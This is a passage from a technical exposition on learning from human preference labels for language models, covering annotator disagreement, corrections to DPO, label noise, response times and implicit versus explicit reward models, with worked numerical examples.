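So far each annotator has made a single choice. Suppose instead that each makes two, about different prompts, and the developer records that both came from the same person. In the population where half have a weight of 2 on length and half have −2, each choice on its own is still equally likely to go either way. But someone who picks the longer response once will probably do so again. If both pairs differ by one unit of length, 79% of people choose the longer response both times or the shorter both times, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent. The developer needs only an anonymous code for each annotator to see this pattern, and the annotators don't have to do any extra work.

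With more choices per person, the developer can estimate each taste vector separately, under a condition given by Chidambaram and colleagues. For a single annotator with taste vector w, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal w · d, where d is the difference between the responses' features. If the annotator judges as many pairs as there are features, and no pair's d is a linear combination of the others, these equations have exactly one solution for w. If the only features were relevance, informativeness and style, three such pairs would be enough.

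However, this calculation starts from the annotator's choice probabilities, and a developer sees only the choices themselves. One choice per pair doesn't reveal the probability behind it, so an estimate needs many more pairs than features. With thousands of features, no annotator could judge enough pairs. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that the number of pairs per person would have to keep growing as reward models get richer. Most methods therefore combine information across people. The earlier results on mixtures that Zhang and colleagues review often rely on groups of comparisons from the same type of annotator, and one widely used technique needs at least three.

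### Correcting DPO with two linked choices

If the goal is only the average reward, two choices per person already help. Shirali and colleagues start from an approximation to the pooled choice probability. Let m be the average reward gap between two responses and V its variance across annotators. Then

pooled probability ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term, as if everybody agreed. For positive m the curve bends downwards, so σ″(m) is negative, and disagreement pulls the pooled probability towards one half.

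Anonymous data can't supply V. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimizes an average loss over such data can estimate it consistently. When choices are linked by annotator, they train a second model to predict how often the same annotator will choose a given response in one pair and a given response in another. They then apply this model to two copies of the same pair. Let p be an annotator's probability of choosing the first response. The model predicts the average of p², the probability of choosing the first response both times, and the average of p(1 − p), the probability of choosing it once and then switching. These two averages add up to the average of p. Subtracting the square of that sum from the average of p² gives the variance of p, and dividing the variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve at m gives an estimate of V. No annotator has to judge the same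 pair twice if the model generalizes well from different pairs to identical ones.

In the earlier example, the gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and people choose the better response 65% of the time instead of 73%. The average of p² is 0.507 and the average of p is 0.648, so the variance of p is 0.088 and the estimate of V is 2.3. The corrected formula predicts 63%, which is much closer to 65%, even though the true V is 4. The approximation treats the logistic curve as a parabola, and it gets worse as disagreement grows.

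The correction worked reasonably well in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of annotator. The average reward was highest for the responses that the two outer types liked best, but DPO favoured compromise responses between the two. Corrected DPO favoured the right responses, and it came closer to the optimal policy when the correction was stronger than the formula specifies. That may be because the approximation leaves out further terms, but a developer would have to tune the strength without knowing the optimal policy.

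### Why disagreement can't enter a direct loss

Suppose the developer knows every annotator's type, the types are equally common, and one annotator of each type judges every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then recover the policy for the average reward exactly by using only the pairs on which all the types agree.

For example, if two types have reward gaps between a and b of 3 and −1, the average gap is 1. The probability that both choose a is σ(3) · σ(−1), or 25.6%, and the probability that both choose b is σ(−3) · σ(1), or 3.5%. The ratio is exp(3 − 1), or 7.4, because the odds for the two types multiply, so their gaps add. The log-odds among the unanimous cases are therefore 2, which is the number of types times the average gap. This is why the new loss multiplies the implicit reward gap in the DPO loss by the number of types and uses only unanimous pairs. Across both types,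 people choose a 61% of the time, so ordinary DPO would fit a gap of 0.45.

The method discards 71% of the pairs in this example, and that share grows with the number of types. If ten types each choose at random, they all agree on only about one pair in 500.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy, and that always leads to the right policy with unlimited data, must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The implicit reward gap is a single number, which should equal the average gap across types. When all the types agree, the odds of their choosing a over b depend only on this average. When three types choose a and one chooses b, the probability of that result also depends on how the gaps are distributed among the types, which the policy can't represent.

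A developer can avoid the restriction by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores and using the averages to relabel the data for ordinary DPO. This method uses every choice, but it requires training and storing several models. Averaging the scores also requires a common unit for everyone's rewards.

An experiment with Llama-3-8B tested the loss for unanimous pairs. The researchers relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A model trained with DPO on anonymous choices agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the new loss raised this to 71.7%. For an explicit reward model, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. But to create the training data, the researchers kept sampling choices for each pair until all three types agreed. The comparison doesn't account for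 the discarded judgments, which would cost money to collect from human annotators.

### How EM-DPO finds types

Chidambaram and colleagues developed EM-DPO for cases where the annotators' types are unknown. It assumes there are K types and trains one policy for each. It uses expectation–maximization, a standard way to fit mixtures that alternates between estimating which type each annotator belongs to and updating the model of each type.

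The data must show which choices came from the same annotator, because the algorithm's first step uses all of an annotator's choices to estimate their type. For each type, it multiplies together the probabilities that the implicit rewards of that type's policy give to the annotator's choices, then multiplies the result by the current estimate of the type's share of the population. It rescales these products to sum to one, which gives the probability that the annotator belongs to each type. For example, suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator has made three choices, each with a probability of 0.8 under the first policy and 0.4 under the second. The products of the choice probabilities are 0.512 and 0.064, so the annotator has an 89% probability of belonging to the first type, compared with 67% if they had made only one of these choices.

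In the second step, the algorithm sets each type's share to the average membership probability across annotators. It then trains each policy with the DPO loss on everybody's choices, weighted by how likely each annotator is to belong to that type. The choices of the annotator in the example get a weight of 0.89 in training the first policy and 0.11 in training the second. With menus of three or more options, the multinomial logit formula replaces σ. The two steps then repeat, and as the policies fit their types better, they separate the annotators more sharply.

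If all the policies started identical, every annotator would be equally likely to belong to each type and the policies would never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore begin with a rough grouping from K-means, a simple clustering algorithm. They acknowledge that the result can depend on this starting point. The developer also has to choose K, the number of types, and real tastes may not fall into separate types.

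### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested whether a third option helps in practice, using a simulation that included users with opposite weights, w and −w. They used 990 short phrases from a personality test, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five traits. Each simulated user had one of three personalities. P1 and P2, which put exactly opposite weights on the traits, each made up 30% of users, and P3 made up the other 40%. Every user made one choice, from either two or three phrases, following the logit formula.

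The choices of P1 and P2 cancel completely in the two-option data, which are therefore the same as if 40% of users were P3 and the rest were indifferent. For each personality, the table shows results for the policy in each set that suits it best. The reward margin is the average gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected phrases, and accuracy is the share of test choices that the policy ranks correctly.

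| Method | Margin for P1, P2, P3 | Accuracy for P1, P2, P3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with known types | 0.977, 1.226, 0.696 | 76%, 77%, 71% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.152, 0.423, 0.729 | 58%, 58%, 63% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 0.116, 0.134, 0.585 | 52%, 55%, 65% |
| K-means, then DPO, three options | 0.246, 0.257, 0.688 | 56%, 56%, 59% |
| K-means, then DPO, two options | 0.222, 0.223, 0.546 | 54%, 55%, 58% |
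| One DPO model | 0.031, 0.020, 0.228 | 53%, 51%, 67% |

With two options, EM-DPO learned something about P3 and little about the other two, as the theory predicts. A third option increased the margin for all three personalities and improved accuracy for P1 and P2. But the margins for P1 and P2 were still only 16% and 35% of what DPO achieved with known types. The theorem guarantees recovery with unlimited users and sufficiently varied features, but not that one choice per user is enough to train good policies on a finite dataset.

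The evidence for the third option is also weaker than it looks. Choosing the best of three phrases gives more information than choosing the better of two, so some improvement would be likely even without opposite personalities. Accuracy for P3 fell slightly, and a single DPO model had the highest accuracy for P3 of any method that didn't know the types. For P1, simple clustering gave a larger margin than EM-DPO. Given these exceptions, Chidambaram and colleagues overstate the result when they describe EM-DPO with three options as the best combination on both measures.

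Their other experiment suggests that linking choices may help more. It used international opinion polls to simulate 1,500 users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, each of whom answered 32 two-option questions. EM-DPO wasn't given the users' countries, but its accuracy was between 71% and 77%, about the same as for DPO models trained separately on each country. Its reward margins were larger than those models' margins, but that isn't evidence of better policies, because a margin also depends on how far training has moved the policy. A single DPO model scored between 68% and 75%, so there was little room to improve accuracy. The countries mostly agreed on which answer was better, or at least their differences affected few of the test pairs.

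### One policy from several types

A developer who can't tell a user's type still needs a single policy. Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies from EM-DPO by minimizing the largest regret, where a type's regret is the average reward it loses compared with its own best policy. Their practical version repeatedly retrains one policy with DPO, giving more weight to the types with the most regret at that point. On the opinion polls, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for an ordinary DPO model and 3.54 for picking one of the separate policies at random.

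The regret rule doesn't depend on the unknown level of each type's rewards, unlike the rule that maximizes the reward of the worst-off person. Regret is a difference between two rewards for the same type, so any constant added to both cancels. But the unit of reward doesn't cancel, so if one type cares just as much as another but chooses less consistently, its regret will look smaller and the combined policy will protect it less.

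## Telling noise from disagreement

Training separate policies for different types of annotator makes sense only if the differences between annotators last. Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses. They may all be unsure, so any of them might answer differently next week. Half may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Or none of them may prefer either, and they picked one only because the form required an answer.

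DPO gives the two responses equal implicit rewards in all three cases. A developer who knew the cause could do better, for example by training a separate policy for each camp when two camps firmly disagree, or by dropping a pair that nobody can rank.

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator who liked iced coffee and another who liked hot coffee. A model fitted to their anonymous choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither liked. In this toy case, the researchers separated the two tastes without knowing who had made which choice, but the same approach failed in their larger language experiment.

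### What anonymous labels leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of data would separate the three explanations. For a pair of responses a and b, count a preference for a as +1, a preference for b as −1, and anything else as 0. The zeros include ties, refusals and cases where the annotator can't compare the responses. Each pair then has three unknown quantities:

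- The average direction, μ, is the average of these numbers over the population.
- Lasting disagreement is the variance, across annotators, of each person's own long-run average.
- The tie rate is how often people would give neither answer if the form allowed it.

Saravanan and colleagues assume that people with no preference, when forced to choose, pick either option with equal probability. They don't assume the logit formula or any other reward model.

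Anonymous choices identify only μ, which is twice the share choosing a, minus one. The other two quantities just have to satisfy

tie rate ≤ 1 − |μ|, and lasting disagreement ≤ 1 − tie rate − μ².

If 70% of people choose a, μ is 0.4. The tie rate could then be anything from 0 to 60%, and lasting disagreement anything from 0 to 0.84. An even split leaves even more room, but the three explanations would differ in other data:

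| Explanation of an even split | Two annotators differ | One annotator reverses when asked again | Annotators abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced ties | 50% | 50% | 100% |

### Asking the same annotator twice

Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. One annotator who judges the same pair twice gives different answers with probability (1 − m²)/2, where m is that person's own average. Averaging over annotators and subtracting gives

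lasting disagreement = 2 × (rate at which two annotators differ − rate at which one annotator reverses).

Suppose two annotators differ 40% of the time, and one annotator reverses their own choice 15% of the time when shown the same pair again. The total variance of the labels is 2 × 0.40 = 0.8. People's own inconsistency accounts for 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 of this, and lasting disagreement accounts for the remaining 0.5. Without the repeated labels, lasting disagreement could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

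Repeats reveal the size of the disagreement but not its form. The numbers in the example would arise if 77% of people leaned towards a and 23% towards b, with everyone choosing their favourite 92% of the time. They would also arise if 57% always chose a, 13% always chose b and 30% tossed a coin. (Recovering the whole distribution of tastes needs the richer data described earlier.)

The estimate is fairly precise with a moderate number of repeats. If 100 annotators judge the pair twice and the overall share is already well known, the 95% interval is about 0.5 ± 0.14. When few people have labelled a pair, the simplest estimate is too low on average, because the square of a noisy estimate of μ is on average larger than μ². With ten anonymous labels on an evenly split pair, it is too low by 0.1 on average. Saravanan and colleagues show how to correct this bias.

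A developer who only wants the average lasting disagreement over a dataset needs far fewer labels per pair. One annotator can judge each pair twice and a second can judge it once. Three labels are too few to estimate lasting disagreement well for a single pair, but the formula is linear in the two disagreement rates, so the developer can average each rate over thousands of pairs and apply the formula to the averages.

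This assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's tastes. Someone who remembers the first answer may simply repeat it. If memory prevented half of the reversals in the example, the reversal rate would fall to 7.5% and lasting disagreement would appear to be 0.65. Leaving a few weeks between the two judgments should help. Someone who habitually picks whichever response is shown first will look consistent if the order stays the same and inconsistent if it changes, so a developer should try both keeping the order and swapping it.

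The 40% and 15% are made-up figures. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data, so their paper gives no reversal rate for real annotators. A published figure for agreement between annotators can't stand in for that rate, because it doesn't measure how often people reverse their own choices.

### Letting annotators abstain

Adding a "neither" button identifies the tie rate directly. In the example, the repeated labels limit the tie rate to at most 30%, because people who choose at random would reverse their choice half the time. The button would show whether those random choices came from people with no preference or from people whose preference keeps changing. Together, the repeated labels and the button identify all three quantities.

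The assumption that people break ties with a fair coin matters a lot when they have no button for reporting a tie. Suppose 35% of people prefer a, 45% prefer b, and 20% have no preference and pick a because it is longer. Then 55% choose a, although more people prefer b. If the developer doesn't know how people break ties, anonymous choices don't identify even the direction of the average preference. Repeating the question won't expose this, because people who always break ties by picking the longer response look as if they have a firm preference. Randomizing the order of the responses makes tie-breaking fair if people break ties by position, but not if they break them by length.

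A single button for every kind of non-answer still groups annotators who find two responses equally good with those who can't compare them. With separate buttons, researchers can measure how common each group is. If the annotators also see the pair twice, researchers can tell whether the same people abstain both times.

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a rule. If the tie rate is above a threshold, the developer collects richer feedback or abstains from a verdict. Otherwise, the developer personalizes if lasting disagreement is high and treats the disagreement as noise if it is low. In their simulation, pairs that called for different actions had the same choice shares, so a rule based on 512 anonymous labels per pair did about as well as chance. Adding repeats helped identify the pairs with lasting disagreement, and adding abstention helped identify the ties. Only the rule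 that used both reliably identified all three actions.

The causes of disagreement in real datasets suggest that abstention would often be useful. *Diverging Preferences*, a 2025 study cited by Saravanan and colleagues, found that disagreement often comes from unclear tasks, differences in response style and refusals, rather than simple mistakes. An unclear task can produce lasting disagreement between people with the same values. If a prompt asks for "a short summary", one annotator may expect a sentence and another a paragraph, and both will stick to their interpretation when asked again. A clarifying question may then work better than two policies. Repeated labels can show that a disagreement lasts, but the developer still has to find out why.

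### Random label flips

Some noise has nothing to do with how close two responses are. An annotator may misread the instructions or click the wrong button. Suppose each label has the same probability f of being reversed, whatever the responses. The share of people recorded as choosing a response is then

recorded share = f + (1 − 2f) × true share.

If 20% of labels are random clicks, half of them will be right by luck, so f is 10%.

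Flips shrink large reward gaps by a larger factor than small ones. With f at 10%, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.78 and a true gap of 3 as 1.83. No recorded share can exceed 90%, so no gap can appear larger than log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. A larger noise scale would shrink every gap by the same factor. Flips can therefore make the data fail the triangle test even when everyone has the same rewards and follows the logit formula. For three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, flips at the same 10% rate raise the triangle sum from 0 to 0.14.

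Economists have studied the same problem in survey data. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) showed in *Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting* that ordinary logit and probit estimates are inconsistent when some recorded choices are wrong, meaning that they stay wrong even with unlimited data. They correct for this by including the error rates in the likelihood and estimating them together with the other coefficients. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* summarizes their result that, when errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables, a variable's effect on the recorded choice probability shrinks by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error rates. If 10% of choices are flipped in each direction, the measured effect is 80% of the true effect.

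### When the flip rate is identified

The flip rate can't be determined from one pair of responses. If one response is recorded as preferred 68% of the time, the reward gap could be 1 with 10% of the labels flipped, or 0.78 with none flipped. More pairs help only if their rewards are related.

Three responses to one prompt can be enough to identify the flip rate. If their rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and 10% of labels are flipped, the better response is recorded as preferred 68% of the time for the first and second responses, 68% for the second and third, and 80% for the first and third. The reward gap between the first and third must equal the sum of the other two gaps, and 10% is the only flip rate below one half at which the gaps inferred from these shares add up. If two of the responses were equally good, however, the gaps would add up at every flip rate, so these comparisons could not identify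 it.

The restriction to flip rates below one half is necessary because the data would look the same if 10% of labels were flipped, or if 90% were flipped and people's true rewards were exactly the opposite. Assuming that labels are right more often than wrong rules out the second case.

The triangle calculation also relies on the logit formula. A triangle sum of 0.14 could come from annotators with different tastes or from a different link function, and the calculation would count either as flips. Very easy pairs give more direct evidence. If one response is gibberish and 10% of annotators still choose it, flips are the likely explanation. But that 10% rate applies to other pairs only if annotators make mistakes equally often on easy and hard pairs.

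### What robust DPO losses assume

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the DPO loss for a flip rate that they assume is known. Write z for the implicit reward gap between the recorded winner and loser, and ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the usual loss. Their loss is

[ (1 − f) ℓ(z) − f ℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2f).

This works because, when we average over whether the label was flipped, the terms containing the loss for the wrong label cancel, and the coefficients on the loss for the right label add up to (1 − f)² − f² = 1 − 2f. Dividing by 1 − 2f then leaves exactly the loss that clean labels would have given.

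An older method, conservative DPO, uses label smoothing. It adds the second term instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide. This pulls the fitted gaps further towards zero, although the flips have already shrunk them. With f at 10% and unlimited data, the three methods fit these gaps:

| True gap | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 3 |
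| 6 | 2.18 | 1.51 | 6 |

Conservative DPO has an advantage when each pair has one label, because its loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, which keeps the gap from growing forever. Robust DPO's loss on a single label keeps falling without limit as the gap grows. The size of its slope never drops below 0.125, whereas the slope of ordinary DPO approaches zero. Robust DPO therefore makes the problem of unanimous pairs worse for a very flexible policy. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by assuming that the policy's parameters are bounded.

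The likelihood approach of Hausman and colleagues leads to a third loss, −log[(1 − f)σ(z) + fσ(−z)]. Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because its average differs from that of the clean loss, but its minimum is still in the right place if f is correct. It also limits the effect of any one wrong label, because the loss on it never exceeds −log f, or 2.30 when f is 10%.

Correcting for flips doesn't restore the lost information. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, robust DPO at a flip rate of f needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels as DPO needs with clean data, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

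In the main test of robust DPO, researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and the researchers reversed 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

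The film review test favours the method because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate. In practice, they choose the rate by cross-validation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that rates from 5% to 20% cover most real annotation noise, but that range is too wide to determine the reward. If 80% of recorded labels favour one response, the corrected reward gap is 1.61 at a flip rate of 5% and infinite at 20%.

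Mistakes may also be more common on difficult pairs. Suppose annotators reverse no labels on a clear pair with a gap of 2, but reverse 20% on a subtle pair with a gap of 0.5. Ordinary DPO fits gaps of 2 and 0.30. Correcting both pairs for the average flip rate of 10% gives 3.70 and 0.37. The true ratio between the gaps is 4, but ordinary DPO raises it to 6.8 and the correction raises it to 10. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in experiments where the corrected loss did well under random flips but lost its advantage when an attacker concentrated the flips on chosen pairs.

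The most serious risk is treating real disagreement as noise. If 10% of annotators firmly prefer b and everyone else firmly prefers a, the labels look the same as if everyone preferred a and 10% of labels were wrong. With the assumed flip rate f set to 10%, robust DPO fits an infinite reward gap between a and b, and the policy never generates b. Having the same annotators label the pair again would expose the error, because those who firmly prefer b would choose it again, while accidental flips don't usually recur.

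### Noise that differs between pairs or annotators

Even repeating the same comparison can't separate a weak preference from a noisy judgment, because how often people reverse their choices, like how often they choose each response, depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to the noise scale. If all prompts share the same noise scale, only the unit of reward remains unknown, but if the scale varies between prompts, we can't tell on which prompts people's preferences are strongest.

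Differences between annotators are slightly easier to study. If one annotator reverses 10% of the time on a pair and another reverses 30% of the time, the second annotator's ratio of preference to noise is about half the first's. Giving the second annotator's labels less weight is reasonable if that person is careless, but unfair if they have a weaker preference.

Several methods let the scale vary anyway. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch according to data quality, and that another method adjusts the scale for ambiguous pairs. Khorasani and colleagues combine ratings of preference strength with a scale for each prompt, which they estimate in two stages. They first train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts. They then compare each policy's reward gaps on its held-out prompts with the ratings,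 and a small network learns which prompts have larger errors. The network can at most double or halve the scale.

The result depends on how the method combines the scale with the ratings. Suppose a rating sets a target gap of 1 and the scale is 2. One version of the method divides the policy's gap by the scale before subtracting the rating, so the policy needs a gap of 2 to meet the target. The other subtracts first, so the target stays at 1 but the loss penalizes departures from it less sharply. Khorasani and colleagues also prove that variation in response length alone can make the fitted scale differ between prompts. A large fitted scale may therefore reflect long responses or a poor auxiliary policy rather than uncertain annotators.

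MixDPO replaces the fixed β in the DPO loss with a lognormal or gamma distribution that it learns during training, and averages the predicted probability of each choice over that distribution. This represents people who agree on which response is better but differ in how sharply they distinguish the two. Because β is always positive, the model can't represent people with opposite preferences. It can fit an even split only by giving both responses the same implicit reward, even if half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

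Imai and colleagues use the variance of β to measure how much preferences vary in a dataset. This variance was generally lower for Anthropic's dialogue data than for PRISM and Community Alignment, which draw on more varied annotators and values. But doubling every log-ratio gap and halving every β divides the variance by four without changing the loss. The average β was also lower for Anthropic's data, so part of the difference in variance may come from scale. Dividing the variance by the squared mean would remove the effect of scale, but randomly flipped choices or opposite tastes could still flatten the choice curve much as a varying β does.

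The effects on the trained models were mixed. GPT-4-Turbo compared their answers with those of the starting model on 425 test prompts per dataset:

| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama 3.2 1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Llama 3.2 1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

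The gamma version lost 11 and 17 percentage points on Anthropic's data, which is hard to reconcile with Imai and colleagues' claim that the method falls back to ordinary DPO when preferences are uniform. The lognormal version looks safer, and it increased the implicit preference margins of every demographic group in PRISM. As with EM-DPO, though, larger margins are weak evidence of better answers.

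### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can therefore reveal preferences without an assumption about the distribution of the noise. Choices alone can't do this, because an unusual noise distribution can cause the less valued option to be chosen more often.

The condition given by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues is easy to check by counting how many people chose a and how many chose b within each time limit. If a is ahead at every limit, its average utility is at least as high as b's. They describe the condition as a weaker version of first-order stochastic dominance, in which one cumulative distribution lies entirely to one side of another.

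Let D be the utility of a minus that of b at the moment of choice, including the random shocks. A quick choice means D is far from zero. If a is ahead at every time limit, then for every positive c, D is above c at least as often as it is below −c. So the average of D can't be negative, and since the shocks average to zero, the average utility gap can't be either.

In the earlier population, where 30% prefer a by 10 and 70% prefer b by 1, most of the quickest choices will be for a, but b wins slightly more choices overall. The condition fails in both directions, so response times don't show which response has the higher average. Still, a developer who checked the times would have a reason to distrust the narrow majority for b. The method also requires speed to relate to strength of preference in the same way for everyone. If the supporters of a read faster, their speed isn't evidence of how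 much they care.

With stronger assumptions about the noise, we can learn more from response times. If the noise is symmetric, we can infer what people prefer between options that nobody compared directly. If it also has the same distribution for every pair, we can predict how often people would choose each option.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which an annotator gradually accumulates evidence for one response or the other. The evidence moves at an average rate equal to the reward gap r, with random fluctuations, and the annotator chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at +A or −A. The choice probability is σ(2Ar), so choices alone look like ordinary logit data. The average decision time is A · tanh(Ar)/r, or A² if r is zero. If A is 1, dividing the average choice, coded as +1 or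 −1, by the average time gives r exactly.

Decision times are especially informative when preferences are strong. When A is 1, people choose the better response 98.2% of the time if the gap is 2 and 99.97% of the time if it is 4. Distinguishing the two gaps from choices alone would take many labels, but the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds that response times add most when preferences are strong.

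In this model, response times can also distinguish a weak preference from a hasty judgment. An annotator with a gap of 1 and a barrier of 1 picks the better response 88% of the time. A more cautious annotator with a gap of 0.5 and a barrier of 2 does too, but takes four times as long. This comparison assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for both annotators. Doubling the gap, the barrier and the size of the fluctuations changes neither choices nor times, so the unit of utility is still arbitrary.

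Sawarni and colleagues assume that all annotators share one reward. If half the annotators prefer a by 2 and half prefer b by 2, the average choice is zero and their formula returns a gap of zero. But the average response time of these annotators is 0.48, while that of indifferent annotators would be 1. Response times could therefore help distinguish two groups with firm, opposing preferences from one group of unsure people, even if every annotator judges the pair only once. They help less with forced ties, since someone with no preference may click quickly just to move on.

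Each label comes with only one response time, which is a very noisy measure of the average for that pair. Sawarni and colleagues therefore first fit a rough reward and a rough model of decision times, then use a loss designed so that small errors in either barely affect the final reward. Their estimates were more accurate than those from choices alone on synthetic data and in a partly synthetic test with images. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar model for people with different tastes. It proves that a model which learns from examples in its prompt can't always adapt to a new person's reward from choices alone, and that response times remove this obstacle, but it assumes that the examples come from several annotators who share a reward.

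Text makes response times harder to use. The model describes the time spent deciding, but the measured time also includes reading. At 250 words a minute, reading two 200-word answers takes over a minute and a half, and most of the variation in total time may come from length and reading speed. Sawarni and colleagues show that their loss tolerates small errors in the correction for reading time, but that tolerance may not be enough for long answers. A developer could reduce the problem by showing the responses first and starting the clock when the annotator reports having finished reading, although some annotators will already have decided by then.

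## Choosing between an implicit and an explicit reward

A developer with a set of pairwise choices can train a policy on them directly with DPO, or use the older two-stage method of fitting an explicit reward model and then training a policy against it. Both methods fit the same logit model to the same data, so they share many problems.

### What the two routes share

Suppose the reward and policy networks are unrestricted and training always finds the exact optimum. The two-stage route fits a reward r and then finds the optimal policy for it. That policy's implicit reward differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, so the policy also minimizes the DPO loss. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two routes agree for any dataset, however small or unbalanced. Their proof assumes that the reward model and the policy can express the same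 rewards, and that the policy network can represent the best policy.

An explicit reward model doesn't correct bad data. Like DPO, it ranks responses by Borda score when annotators disagree, and it returns the same closest logit model when no single score per response fits their choices. It also can't separate a weak preference from a noisy one. If annotators always choose the same response in a pair, its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows, just as DPO's does.

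Some criticisms of DPO apply equally to the two-stage route. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that if a DPO-type loss improves a policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must worsen the policy on prompts where the reference was already ideal, meaning that it reflected people's preferences proportionally. For example, people might choose a over b 73% of the time, and the reference might already write a at that rate. With β at 1, DPO multiplies the odds of a by e, so the trained policy writes a 88% of the time. Exact reinforcement learning with the true reward would also give 88%, because it maximizes the same objective. A developer who would rather keep the 73% needs a different objective, such as the one Hu and colleagues propose, whether the reward is implicit or explicit.

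### When the policy can't express the reward

DPO uses the same parameters to represent the reward and to generate text. Gopalan and colleagues describe the implicit rewards a policy can express as a surface in the space of all possible rewards. DPO projects the true reward onto a point on this surface, and which point depends on the mix of comparisons.

In their earlier example, the best, middle and worst responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, while the implicit rewards of the one-parameter policy are always −βθ, βθ and 0, apart from a constant. The surface is therefore a line, and the true rewards don't lie on it. The two-stage route can avoid the problem by using a separate network for the reward. An unrestricted reward model learns the gaps between 2, 1 and 0 from any mix of comparisons that connects the responses, and reinforcement learning then looks for the best value of θ. With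 clean, unlimited data and β at 10, the results are:

| Method and comparisons | θ | Average true reward | Reward minus divergence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all middle–worst | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DPO, nearly all best–worst | −0.20 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Two-stage, any connected mix | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

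The row for middle–worst comparisons shows the reversal from the earlier example. When nearly all the comparisons are between the best and worst responses, DPO moves the policy in the right direction but too far, so the penalty outweighs the extra reward.

The two-stage route can't lower the average reward in this setting if the reward model has learned the true reward and reinforcement learning finds the optimum. The policy could stay at the reference, where the penalty is zero, so any policy that scores better after the penalty must have at least as much average reward as the reference. Gopalan and colleagues' more detailed geometric results also assume a large β, which keeps the policy so close to the reference that the curved surface is nearly flat. If the reward model had the same single parameter as the policy, fitting it to the middle–worst comparisons would give rewards of −1, 1 and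 0, and the two-stage route would end at the same bad policy as DPO.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds a free number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. The developer trains these numbers together with the policy, then discards them. They let the fitted reward leave the surface, but a constraint keeps them from fitting any part of the reward that should change the policy. In the example, raising the probability of the best response moves θ down exactly as much as raising that of the middle response moves it up, so the constraint makes their free numbers equal. Reproducing the true rewards then requires implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 plus free numbers of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. This gives θ = −0.05 whatever the mix of comparisons, almost exactly the two-stage answer. For large networks, AuxDPO enforces the constraint only approximately,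 one batch at a time.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. AuxDPO also had a clear advantage when the researchers trained only a small part of the network, as the theory predicts. The comparison didn't include a two-stage method, so it doesn't show how close AuxDPO gets to its target. Some of the gain could also have another cause, since AuxDPO's free number for each response might absorb the effect of mislabelled pairs.

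### Which network is the weak link

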